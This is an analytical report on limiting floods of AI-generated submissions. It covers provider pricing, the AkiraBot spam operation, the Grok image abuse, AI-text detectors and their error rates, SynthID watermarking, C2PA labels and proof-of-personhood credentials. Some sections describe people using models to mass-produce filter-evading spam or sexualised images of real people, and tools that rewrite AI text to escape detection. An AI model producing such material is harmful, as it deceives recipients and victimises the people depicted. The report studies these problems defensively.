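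The council spends ten minutes on each letter, which costs $3.33 at the same wage. To make senders pay that much per letter, OpenAI would have to raise Luna's price 10,000-fold, to $5,000 per million tokens. OpenAI often can't price letters separately, so a software company that now pays $6 for 12 million tokens would owe $60,000.

Prices are also falling. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July 2026, from about $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Less than two months later, OpenAI's cheapest current model was GPT-6 Luna, at $0.50. Axios mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, so a provider that raised its prices to reduce volume would probably lose customers to them.

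When token prices fall, any limit set in dollars allows more output. Before the July price cut, $500 would have paid for about 125,000 letters from Luna, and it now pays for 1.5 million.

### AkiraBot

The clearest case of a provider's customer flooding other people with messages is AkiraBot, a program that advertised search-engine marketing to small businesses through the contact forms and chat boxes on their websites. *AkiraBot*, by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, explains how it worked. The program copied some text from each website and sent it to an OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, with a template for a marketing message. The model returned a version that mentioned what the business did. Because every message was different, spam filters could not simply look for repeated wording.

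The program's logs listed more than 420,000 targeted websites. It had succeeded in sending spam to at least 80,000 of them.

SentinelLABS discovered the operation through archives of the program's files, the oldest dated September 2024. The files contained the logs and two OpenAI keys. The Hacker News (2025) reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had disabled the key in response to these findings, and TechSpot also wrote that OpenAI acted after SentinelLABS alerted it. About seven months passed between the oldest files and the public report. The keys may not have been in use the whole time, and OpenAI may have had suspicions of its own, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI found AkiraBot first.

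This weakens the idea that receivers see the total. A small business might have found one odd message and had no way of knowing about the other 80,000 websites. OpenAI had the requests in its own systems under two keys, so it could see the volume much more easily than any of the recipients could. The council's situation is different because all of its letters come to one office.

OpenAI would still have needed to know what to look for. Suppose the model read 1,000 tokens and wrote 130 for each message. Even if it wrote one for each of the 420,000 websites, the total cost would have been about $100 at GPT-4o mini's listed prices. Over seven months, it would have written about 2,000 messages a day, which is light use for a business customer. The instructions asked for a marketing message, and a legitimate agency might also request thousands, each adapted to a different company. AkiraBot's behaviour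 looked much more suspicious on the websites, where it disguised its connections and got past tests meant to keep out bots.

Disabling the key took away that access to the model, but the operator still had the program and the list of websites. SentinelLABS expected the campaign to keep evolving. It also found spam from 2023 that matched one of the program's fixed templates, so the operator may not have needed a model at all. It suggested that defenders block the web domains the messages advertised, since the wording no longer followed a consistent pattern. The websites and their hosts can do that whichever model the operator uses next.

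### Grok and X

In January 2026 xAI restricted image generation by its model Grok after users had mass-produced sexualised images of real people, including children. Many users made their requests in public posts on the social network X, where Grok posted the results. xAI owned both X and Grok, so it could see the requests, the images and how widely they spread. It could also change the model, close accounts and delete posts.

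The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. A subscription is both a price and a weak identity check, since a payment card is harder to replace than a free account. But subscribers could still request the same kind of image. Within days, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers.

Even one of these images could do serious damage, so the case is weak evidence about benign requests that become a problem only in large numbers. xAI could make Grok refuse a type of image that hardly anyone has a good reason to request, but a similar rule would not work for letters to the council.

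Common ownership would also help less with the letters to the council. A company that ran both the chatbot and the residents' email could count the letters its customers sent. But it would still have to decide which of 10,000 sincere people should not have written, and it would not know about letters written and sent with other companies' services. Combining everyone's chatbot records with their email would also intrude considerably on their privacy.

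### What threat reports leave out

The threat reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish are mostly collections of cases about fraud, hacking and covert influence. They can be very informative about how a particular group used a model, but they are much less useful for estimating how much misuse there is, because they contain only what the company detected and chose to publish.

AkiraBot is an example of this selection. The public knows about it because an outside company found the files and published its findings. If the operator had hidden the files better, the same spam could have reached the same websites without anyone recording it as AI misuse. Providers may also have several reasons for publishing a case. In its report on fraudulent accounts, for example, Anthropic also argues for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported.

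Threat reports largely leave out surges of benign submissions because they describe people who break the provider's rules, and a resident who writes three letters has broken none. Their absence from the reports is therefore no evidence that such surges are rare. Schmitz and colleagues found the surges they describe by looking at the receiving institutions.

Providers' records also contain little about what happens to a text after the model produces it. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, examined influence campaigns on social media. It found that AI had made production faster and increased its scale, but the content remained poor and reached few real people. The sample has a similar weakness, since it consists of well-documented campaigns and a more successful one might be harder to find.

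Low reach is reassuring if the worry is that propaganda will persuade people, but less so if the worry is harm from volume. The stories sent to *Clarkesworld* caused harm even though they were unpublishable.

None of these records shows how much the volume of output falls when a provider tightens a limit, which would be the most useful thing to know. A provider could find out by lowering the limit for a random group of accounts and comparing their output with everyone else's. It could also see how many accounts reached the limit and how many stopped using the service, but it would need help from other providers or from receivers to find out how many users had switched to another model.

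### If receivers reported floods

A supporter of control by providers could reply that providers do so little about floods of AI output because nobody tells them about the floods, and that receiving institutions could report them.

The AkiraBot case supports keeping searchable records of model output. SentinelLABS could give OpenAI specific evidence because it had the program's files. An ordinary website owner had only the message, but the program apparently posted the model's text automatically. If OpenAI had kept the output and could search it, an exact copy of the message from one website owner might have been enough to find the account. OpenAI could have done this months before SentinelLABS published.

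The same search would work less well if senders edited their letters, or if the provider had agreed not to keep a customer's prompts and answers. A council that doesn't know which provider's model wrote a letter would also have to send it to every provider, including companies that have never had any contact with the resident.

That creates a privacy problem, especially when the receiver is a public body. People who complain about the police or apply for a benefit may not want a technology company to receive their letter or match it to their account. A provider could reduce the risk by telling the council only whether it had found that many letters came from one account, without naming anybody. It would also need to guard against false reports, because a company could report a competitor's advertising as a flood, and an official could report a persistent critic.

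Providers could also share signals with each other. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators about the fraudulent accounts with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and other companies helped it identify some of those responsible. So sharing is possible, at least when the provider is the victim. Providers have less incentive to share when a council receives too many letters to read, because they lose much less and earn money from writing the letters.

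Sharing records would help most against one sender who divides the work among several providers. Suppose a spammer has each of the five companies write 6,000 of the 30,000 letters. If the companies compared payment details or other signs of common control, they might recognise that they had the same customer. If 10,000 real residents had requested the letters instead, the companies would correctly identify them as separate people and have no reason to ban any of them.

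The five companies could instead agree to limit how many letters each person may write. Competition authorities might well object, because rivals would be agreeing to restrict what they sell. An agreement to raise the price of bulk use would look even more like a cartel. Shared blocklists raise a milder version of the problem, because a customer whom one company bans by mistake could lose access to all five, and small providers might have to accept rules written by large ones. A regulator could avoid some of these difficulties by setting the rules itself, and could require companies to share only signs of fraud rather than general information about customers and sales.

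## Tests of AI detectors, watermarks and provenance labels

A receiver that wants to report a flood of AI output to the right provider, or to reject machine-written items, first has to find out where an item came from. There are three main ways to do this.

- A detector is a classifier that examines a finished text and estimates how likely it is that AI wrote it.
- A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider's software puts into the text while the model writes. Readers don't notice it, but anyone with the secret key can test for it.
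- Signed metadata is a record that travels with a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the C2PA record, or manifest, as a set of signed statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI.

| Method | Who has to cooperate | If the sender uses an open-weight model |
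|---|---|---|
| Detector | Only the receiver | The receiver can still use it |
| Watermark | The provider has to add it, and either share the key or check texts for receivers | The sender can generate text without it |
| Signed metadata | The tool has to sign the file, services along the way have to keep the record, and the receiver has to read it | The sender can leave it out |

Users of open-weight models can leave out the watermark and the metadata because neither is normally part of the model's parameters. The software that picks each token from the model's probabilities adds the watermark, and people who run a model themselves control that software. The app that creates the file adds the metadata, and users can choose an app that doesn't. A missing watermark or missing metadata is therefore no evidence that a person made the item.

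### A watermark made of coin flips

Google's SynthID-Text was the first text watermark in a large public chatbot, as far as its developers know. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain how it chooses each token:

1. The software combines the previous four tokens with a secret key to produce a random seed.
2. The seed gives every possible next token a series of scores, usually 30, each of which is 0 or 1 as if by the flip of a coin.
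3. The software in effect draws a large number of candidates from the model's usual probabilities and pairs them off in a knockout tournament. The first score decides the first round, the second score decides the second round, and so on, with ties broken at random.
4. The winner becomes the next token.

The text still reads normally because all the candidates come from the model's own probabilities. But the winning tokens have more ones than chance would produce. To test a text, the provider works out the scores of its tokens again and takes the average:

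score = number of ones ÷ (number of tokens × number of layers)

*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) explains that each score in a text without the watermark is like the flip of a fair coin, so the average should be close to 0.5. A text of 200 tokens with 30 layers has 6,000 scores, one for each token in each layer, and about 3,000 of them should be ones. If the scores are independent, chance produces more than about 3,090 ones, or 51.5%, only 1% of the time. A text of 20 tokens has only 600 scores, so the same 1% threshold rises to almost 55%.

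The watermark is weaker when the model has little choice of next token. If nearly all the candidates are the same token, the tournament can't favour a token with more ones. A benefit claim that consists mostly of names, dates and amounts would therefore be hard to watermark. Editing and paraphrasing also weaken the watermark.

Before introducing SynthID-Text, Google sent a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked version of the model and compared users' ratings of about 20 million responses. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed between watermarked and unwatermarked responses by no more than 0.02%, which chance could easily explain. This is strong evidence that the watermark does not annoy users. Dathathri and colleagues tested detection separately, on smaller models that answered general questions.

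Later work has found some weaknesses. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that each added layer of such a watermark is on average harder to detect than the one before, and that weaker individual layers can make the whole watermark easier to detect. *TextSeal* (2026) uses a statistical test like the coin count instead of SynthID-Text's trained detector, because legal and regulatory users need to know the risk of a wrongful accusation.

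Other companies have begun to use SynthID for images. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) checked 200 images from an OpenAI model, all posted on X, and 200 real images. It found the watermark in 36 of the OpenAI images and none of the real ones. The earliest marked image dates from 25 April 2026, so many of the unmarked OpenAI images probably date from before OpenAI had finished introducing the watermark.

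### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can flag a text that a person wrote (a false positive) or miss one that AI wrote (a false negative). *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. It compared the commercial detector Pangram with general AI models that were simply asked who had written each text.

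In one study, Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts as AI-written, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Each caught about 97% of the fully AI-written texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram. Even Pangram's false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.03%, given the size of the sample. The rate may also be higher on new material: Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human-written, although AI may have written some of those.

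The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. It used 495 passages that well-known authors wrote before ChatGPT, and 297 AI passages for each kind of prompt.

| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, simple prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI passages missed, model imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |

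All three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing.

Some programs rewrite AI text to escape detection. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that one of them made GPTZero miss about half of AI passages in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested another such program and found that both detectors missed more than 96% of the rewritten texts. A detector may therefore work well on people who don't try to hide their use of AI, apparently including most of those who flooded *Clarkesworld*, but badly on a professional spammer.

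General models have so far become much better at telling human writing from machine writing, although Schneier and Sanders predicted on Schneier on Security that neither editors nor technology would be able to keep doing so. Desai and colleagues tested models on 860 documents and measured 55% accuracy for GPT-4o, from 2024, and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Detection is also cheap. Checking 40,000 documents of average length (751 words) would cost a receiver about $15,000 with Pangram at its list price or $1,100 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

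Models can often identify which company's model wrote a text, too. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. A council that received a large number of letters could use this to decide which provider to contact. But for the other eight companies in the test, most of which publish open-weight models, the best result was 35%. The models usually mistook text from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 for Claude's, so the council might wrongly complain to Anthropic.

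### Short texts

Many detectors calculate a score for each token and flag a text if the average exceeds some threshold. The average varies more in a short text, so more human texts exceed the threshold by chance. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive a formula for this. If the threshold gives 1% false positives at length n₀, then at length n the rate is

1 − Φ(2.33 × √(n ÷ n₀))

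where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At half the original length the rate is 5%, and at a quarter it is 12%. The formula assumes that human texts have the same average score at every length, which is true of some detectors but not others.

Janga and Zhan tested three free detectors on texts of different lengths, using thresholds meant to give 5% false positives at 200 tokens. At 10 tokens, a detector called Binoculars flagged 29% of human texts as AI, while another flagged only 1%. A separate threshold for each length kept false positives at about 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 11% of AI texts at 10 tokens and 59% at 200.

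Commercial detectors do better. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false-positive rates that varied by genre, up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. These rates are rough because they had only 160 human-written passages of that length. A 300-word letter to the council is probably long enough for a good detector, but a one-line comment on a planning application isn't.

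### Writers working in a second language

The best-known evidence of bias comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) summarises. Seven detectors flagged many essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test, and one flagged nearly 98% of them. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) points out that the study used a small dataset and that carefully developed detectors don't necessarily have this bias.

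Results vary greatly by detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers. Of the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, Binoculars flagged almost none as AI-written, while four simple statistical detectors flagged almost all.

Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a professionally edited version. Editing reduced one detector's false positive rate from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 25% to 32%, although the author and content were the same. The researchers did not test commercial detectors.

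Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used a commercial detector, GPTZero, on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. It flagged virtually no essays from before ChatGPT, and the researchers found no sign of more false positives among international applicants or applicants who had taken an English test. GPTZero gave the researchers free access.

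Those essays were 250 to 500 words long. Turnitin found that its own detector treated native and non-native writers differently only in texts of fewer than 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Second-language writers are therefore probably most at risk when a receiver uses a weak detector or applies any detector to short texts. Anecdotal evidence suggests that detectors also mistake autistic people's writing for AI, but researchers have studied this much less.

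### Texts that AI has edited

Many receivers allow people to improve the wording of their own texts with AI, but a detector may flag the result. Karr and colleagues took 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015, none of which Pangram or GPTZero flagged, and asked an AI model to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. For 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. Karr and colleagues asked the model for more than a grammar check, so lighter corrections might be flagged less often.

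The detectors also flagged 15% and 9% of the recent abstracts in their original published form. Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. The study can't establish whether the theologians used AI more or the detector made more mistakes on their prose.

A receiver might care more about who had the ideas than who chose the words. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge these separately. When a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or edited the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to the person 99% of the time. When AI had supplied both, it wrongly credited a person with the ideas 11% of the time. Judging the ideas separately is much more useful for a receiver that allows AI editing, though public test documents may be easier to judge than real submissions.

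### Four thousand offenders

The number of false accusations also depends on how many people break the rule. Suppose a receiver bans AI-written work and gets 40,000 submissions, 10% of which break the rule. Its detector catches 90% of those 4,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 36,000. The table compares this with a case where only 1% break the rule.

| Share that breaks the rule | Correct flags | False accusations | Share of flags that are correct |
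|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,600 | 360 | 91% |
| 1% | 360 | 396 | 48% |

In the second case, more than half of the people the receiver accuses are innocent, although the detector is as accurate as before. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, like Gemini's in Desai and colleagues' test, there would be about four false accusations in either case. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide what false-positive rate it can accept and then set each detector's threshold to meet it. In their test, only Pangram could stay below 0.5% and still catch nearly all AI text.

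Edited text can cause far more false accusations than these. Suppose the rule allows AI editing, 10% of people break the rule as before, and 30% of the 36,000 honest people use AI to improve their prose. If the detector flags 64% of those 10,800 texts, as Pangram did with the older abstracts, the receiver falsely accuses 6,912 people for editing alone. With Claude Fable 5.2's error rate on the origin of ideas, the receiver would falsely accuse about 76.

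### Whether platforms keep the labels

Few images have signed metadata. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, checks web images for C2PA manifests, a form of signed metadata. In mid-2026, its *C2PA content credentials* reported manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%.

A platform that receives a file with a manifest can read the manifest and show users a label. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tested this in 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. It ran a second test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools that September, and the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 resulting posts.

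| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's March test | Labelled in Rijsbosch and colleagues' September test |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| X | Not in the test | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not in the test |

Platforms seem to be improving, but the two tests used different files, so they don't show how much each platform improved. Laws have begun to require AI companies to mark their output.

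Many of the failures came from poor coordination. Of the 17 files in the September test, 15 had a signal that standard tools could read, yet TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files and YouTube missed videos from OpenAI and Grok. After the March test, IPTC explained that Meta's tool put its AI label in a metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not read. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's manifests but not Google's.

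Platforms also tend to remove the metadata, so people who download and repost a file pass it on without its history. The Washington Post posted one video from OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms, and none kept the manifest, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise their companies' files. A watermark in the image itself can survive an upload that deletes the metadata.

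Results were worse for posts by ordinary users. Rijsbosch and colleagues sampled 500 posts, mostly on subjects such as war and elections. Only a third of the realistic fakes they identified had a label from the platform, and these fakes had a median of 160,000 views.

All these audits concern images and videos. Signed metadata is even less useful for a letter that a resident pastes into a council's web form, because the form receives the text without the file it came from.

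### When most honest senders use AI

Even a perfect detector would do little about most volume harms. In the admissions study, Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants in 2025, and 69% of international applicants, had submitted at least one mainly AI-written essay, although the programme banned this. AI-written essays were better on average, so an AI label would not have helped the programme find weak essays.

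The same would happen at the council. Suppose that 28,500 of its 30,000 letters are sincere, and that AI helped write 80% of those and all 1,500 of the others. A perfect AI detector would flag 24,300 letters, of which only 6% are insincere. Rejecting all of them would nearly solve the workload problem, since 5,700 letters would remain and the staff can read 5,000. But 22,800 sincere letters would be rejected because AI helped write them. If people had written all 30,000 letters without AI, the detector would flag none, and the office would be just as overloaded.

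A supporter of detection could reply that a receiver can learn from the total number of flags without accusing anyone. If it knows the detector's error rates, it can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example with 4,000 offenders, the detector flags 3,960 of 40,000 submissions, or 9.9%. The formula gives (9.9 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1) = 10%, the correct share of offenders, even though 360 of the flags are wrong. Isley and colleagues' figures show a clear trend, with almost no applicants flagged before ChatGPT and the flagged share rising by about 20 percentage points a year from 2023.

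AI detectors track the trend in AI use more reliably than they measure its exact level. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had classed as AI-written. The detectors agreed on 88% of the 1,000 articles, but in 108 of the 118 disagreements GPTZero classed the article as human-written and Pangram classed it as AI-written, so GPTZero would have produced a lower estimate of AI use. Error rates also change as people switch to new models. Still, a journal could treat a rising share of AI text as a warning to prepare a cap on submissions before its reviewers fall behind.

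Signed origin could also help enforce the cap. A receiver could accept only items signed by a registered sender and count how many each sender submits. Like any cap, this would apply whichever model a sender used. Today's C2PA manifests for AI content suit this poorly because they may name only the company behind the tool. The manifest on the Washington Post's video named OpenAI as its issuer, so a cap on that signature would cover all of OpenAI's customers together. The signature would have to identify the sender instead, and somebody would have to prevent one person from registering many times.

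## Trials of proof of personhood

A cap of three letters per person would not stop the sender who signed 30,000 letters to the council with 10,000 invented names. Computer scientists call this use of false identities a Sybil attack. In a much larger case, bots supplied nearly 18 million of the comments when the US Federal Communications Commission consulted the public on its internet rules in 2017, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024).

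Receivers often ask for a phone number, an email address or a payment card to make such attacks harder. Adler and colleagues argue that these don't show that two accounts belong to different people, because one person can get too many of them. A photograph of someone holding their passport is a stricter check, but AI can fake it. The photograph also gives the receiver the person's name, face and date of birth, when the receiver only needs to know whether that person has registered before.

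### A credential without a name

Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential instead. It shows that its holder is a real person who has not had one from the same issuer before, and it reveals nothing else. It works like this:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government or a company. The issuer checks that they are a person and that it has not already given them a credential. Some of the evidence has to come from the offline world, such as a visit to an office or a passport, because AI can't turn up in person.
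2. The person keeps the credential on their own device.
3. When a website asks for proof, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof. This shows mathematically that the person holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The device also gives the website a pseudonym. The person has the same pseudonym whenever they return to that website, but a different one everywhere else.

A device can make each pseudonym by putting a secret number and the website's name through a hash function, as in Hashcash. The same inputs always give the same result, so the council would recognise someone who had already registered. Nobody can work backwards from the result to the secret number. If the device never reveals that number, the council and a newspaper can't tell that two of their pseudonyms belong to the same person, even if they compare records with the issuer.

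The credential also has to expire, or the issuer has to recheck the holder periodically, so that a stolen or sold credential does not work forever.

### The most that can arrive

If N people hold credentials and the receiver accepts k items from each of them in a given period, then

maximum number of items = N × k

Adler and colleagues recommend several issuers, so that no single one becomes too powerful. Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but the person can get one from every issuer. If the receiver accepts credentials from m issuers and can't tell which ones belong to the same person, the maximum becomes N × k × m. The receivers in the table are invented, except for the office with capacity for 5,000 letters.

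| Who can submit | N | k | Issuers | Maximum | Review capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a learned society, to its journal | 150 | 2 a year | 1 | 300 a year | 400 a year |
| The same members | 150 | 2 a year | 3 | 900 a year | 400 a year |
| All adults in a city, to a public office | 200,000 | 1 a month | 1 | 200,000 a month | 5,000 a month |
| One person who poses as 10,000 residents | 1 | 3 a month | 1 | 3 a month | 5,000 a month |

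The journal can guarantee that its reviewers will keep up with submissions if it accepts credentials from only one issuer. But a society with 150 members already has a membership list, so it hardly needs a new kind of credential to count them.

The guarantee would help the city very little. To be sure of receiving no more than 5,000 letters a month, the office would have to limit each adult to one letter every 40 months. In practice it would rely on most people not writing. With a cap of one letter a month, it could handle letters from up to 2.5% of adults in the same month, but the 10,000 people in the earlier example are 5%.

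The office would also need to know who lives in the city. A personhood credential does not show where its holder lives, so N could be everyone in the world who has one. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could combine it with others, such as one that proves where they live.

### Eighteen million irises

The largest trial so far is World, formerly Worldcoin. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, was co-founded by Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI. Engadget's *Sam Altman's eyeball-scanning ID technology debuts in the US* describes how people enrol. A device the size of a basketball, called the Orb, scans their irises and turns the scan into a code. The company keeps some access to the data to check whether anyone enrols twice. Each person gets some free cryptocurrency and a World ID, which they can use to log in to other services.

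In April 2026 a company executive said that 18 million people had verified themselves with their irises and had used their credentials 150 million times, or about eight times each, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. World had announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, so enrolment had roughly tripled, but it still covered only about one person in 450 worldwide. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*, from June, mentions 450 million users, which is hard to reconcile with either the 18 million people or the 150 million uses.

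Several large companies have adopted World ID or announced plans to. Tinder, the dating service, extended its use of World ID from Japan to the United States, Zoom is adding it to video meetings to guard against deepfakes, and DocuSign is integrating it into electronic signatures. Some musicians planned to use it to keep bots from buying up concert tickets. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World also launched tools for banks in October 2026.

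These figures measure how many people have a World ID and how often they use it, but not whether abuse has fallen. At the April event, Tinder's representative quantified only an improvement in speed, saying that a check that used to take half an hour now takes two minutes. Tinder could learn more by counting scams before and after it introduced World ID. The count would have to cover the whole service, because a low rate among verified accounts might only mean that scammers hadn't verified theirs.

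Services may also accept weaker evidence than an iris scan. World rates its check based on an official document as medium assurance and its selfie check as low. A receiver that accepted selfies could not rely on N × k as much.

World has met resistance from regulators in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea. Adler and colleagues note that some governments restricted its data collection because they believed it broke local law, and some later lifted the restrictions. In June 2026, soon after laying off staff, the company announced that it would scale back in most of its markets and concentrate on five countries. It also plans to charge the services that check whether their users are human.

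### A dollar a year

In October 2023 the social network X began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year. X's *Not A Bot* explains that people who opened an account on the web had to verify a phone number and then pay before they could post, reply, like or repost. New users who didn't pay could still read posts, watch videos and follow accounts, and existing users were not charged.

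After Fortune (2023) reported the plan, X said publicly that the charge was meant to reduce spam and bots and was "not a profit driver". According to MacRumors (2023), X also claimed that subscriptions were the main solution that had worked at scale. Trusted Reviews' *X tests charging new users $1 a year for full access* reported that X's owner, Elon Musk, expected the charge to make manipulation of the platform "1000X harder".

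X promised to share the results soon, and the promise was still on its page about the test in July 2026. Without those results, there is no way to tell whether spam fell. X could compare new accounts in the two countries with new accounts in similar countries that had no charge. It would also need to check whether spammers had registered in other countries to avoid the charge.

Anyone with $10,000 and enough phone numbers can open 10,000 accounts, so the charge does not prove personhood. Its effect depends on how much each account can do. For an account that posts 100 times a day, the charge comes to less than 0.003 cents per post, roughly what the Storm pharmacy spam earned for each email that reached a mail server. If the council charged $1 per account and accepted only three letters from each, the sender with 10,000 invented names would pay 33 cents a letter, about a thousand times the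 price of writing one with GPT-6 Luna. A small charge on accounts is therefore much more effective when the receiver also limits how much each account can send, although a resident with one sincere letter would have to pay the whole dollar.

### Vouching for strangers

Some open-source software projects have started to rely on personal recommendations. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that lets a project refuse contributions from anyone whom an existing contributor has not vouched for. In Hashimoto's description, quoted by Willison (2026), contributors vouch for someone in a comment and can also "denounce" very bad users to block them, and each project sets its own standards. According to *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* (Rudra, 2026), projects can apply the rule to only some areas. Hashimoto's own project,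 the terminal program Ghostty, uses Vouch.

Vouching doesn't prove that an account belongs to a distinct person, because someone could get recommendations for two accounts. But it may reduce volume more than a personhood credential would, because it sets k to zero for all strangers, including real people. An honest newcomer has to find someone to vouch for them before they can show what they can do, much as a new author on arXiv may need an endorsement. People who vouch for newcomers also have to spend time judging them, which offsets some of the time saved on reading code.

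Sharing lists between projects would save some of that time. In *Show HN*, the developer rosslazer presented an index that collects projects' public lists of vouched users and scores each user, giving more weight to recommendations from popular projects. rosslazer hoped that projects would eventually use the scores to approve contributors automatically. A mistake by one popular project could then let a spammer into many others. People might also start asking well-known contributors for recommendations, or offering to pay for them.

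Nobody seems to have measured whether vouching reduces maintainers' workload. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) lists vouching among the responses that researchers still need to assess. A project could test vouching by comparing the hours its maintainers spend on outside contributions before and after adopting it, and by counting how many newcomers later become regular contributors.

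### People without papers

Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people have no official identity document. Many others have no suitable phone or would struggle to use the system. Some issuers don't rely on documents. World scans irises, though people who live far from one of its scanners, called Orbs, can't use it, and other systems rely on people who know each other. Adler and colleagues think exclusion is less likely if the credential is optional and unlocks only extra parts of a service. A council could accept paper letters from people who have no credential. A benefits agency should be more careful, since even a check meant to stop fraud could prevent eligible people from getting help, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge.

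Another objection is that people will stop speaking freely if they have to prove anything about themselves. The credential does not reveal who they are, but they may not believe that, and websites can still track them in other ways, such as through their browsers. Readers may also begin to distrust anyone who is unverified, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Adler and colleagues reply that the alternative could be worse, because institutions overwhelmed by fake accounts may start demanding everyone's legal identity. How much anonymity people would lose depends on what the receiver already asks for. A resident who signs letters with a name and address would lose very little, while a member of an anonymous forum might lose a lot.

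Issuers would also gain power over who can take part in public life. They could refuse people, collect more data than they need or create false credentials for their own use. Adler and colleagues suggest audits, public software code, strict limits on stored data and several competing issuers. However, every extra issuer that a receiver accepts raises the maximum number of items each person can submit. Privacy also makes it harder to catch an issuer that creates false credentials, because receivers can't see who is behind them.

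### Credentials for rent

People can sell or lend a genuine credential. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", in which people prove their personhood and then hand the account to a bot. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve each CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. World's free cryptocurrency may worsen the problem by attracting people who have no other use for a World ID and would lose little by lending it. World's enrolment figures don't show how many credentials have changed hands.

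Renting credentials, like selling unused places under a journal's cap, doesn't break the N × k limit, but it moves the actual volume closer to it. A sender would need 10,000 credentials to send 30,000 letters under a cap of three. If people charged $10 to lend a credential, each letter would cost $3.33, as much as the office spends to read it. If they charged a cent, which is still more than people earn for solving a CAPTCHA, the whole campaign would cost $100.

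The system's privacy also helps a person who rents credentials. Using the same 10,000 credentials at 100 different offices would cut the cost of a letter from $3.33 to about 3 cents. Each office would see different pseudonyms, so the offices could not discover the scheme by comparing them. If one office banned the pseudonyms, the credentials would still work at the other 99. Frequent checks on the holder would make lending less convenient, but would also inconvenience everybody else.

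### When the sender is an agent

A verified person may ask an AI agent to write and submit something for them. This is often legitimate, for example when someone has a disability or finds official forms difficult. The credential then shows that a person is responsible for the submission, but not that they wrote or even read it.

Adler and colleagues think agents could carry proof that they act for a real person, without naming that person. If the agent misbehaved and its owner did nothing, the service could suspend the owner's right to send agents. World introduced a tool for this, AgentKit, in March 2026, and the identity company Okta is launching a similar feature with World's developer.

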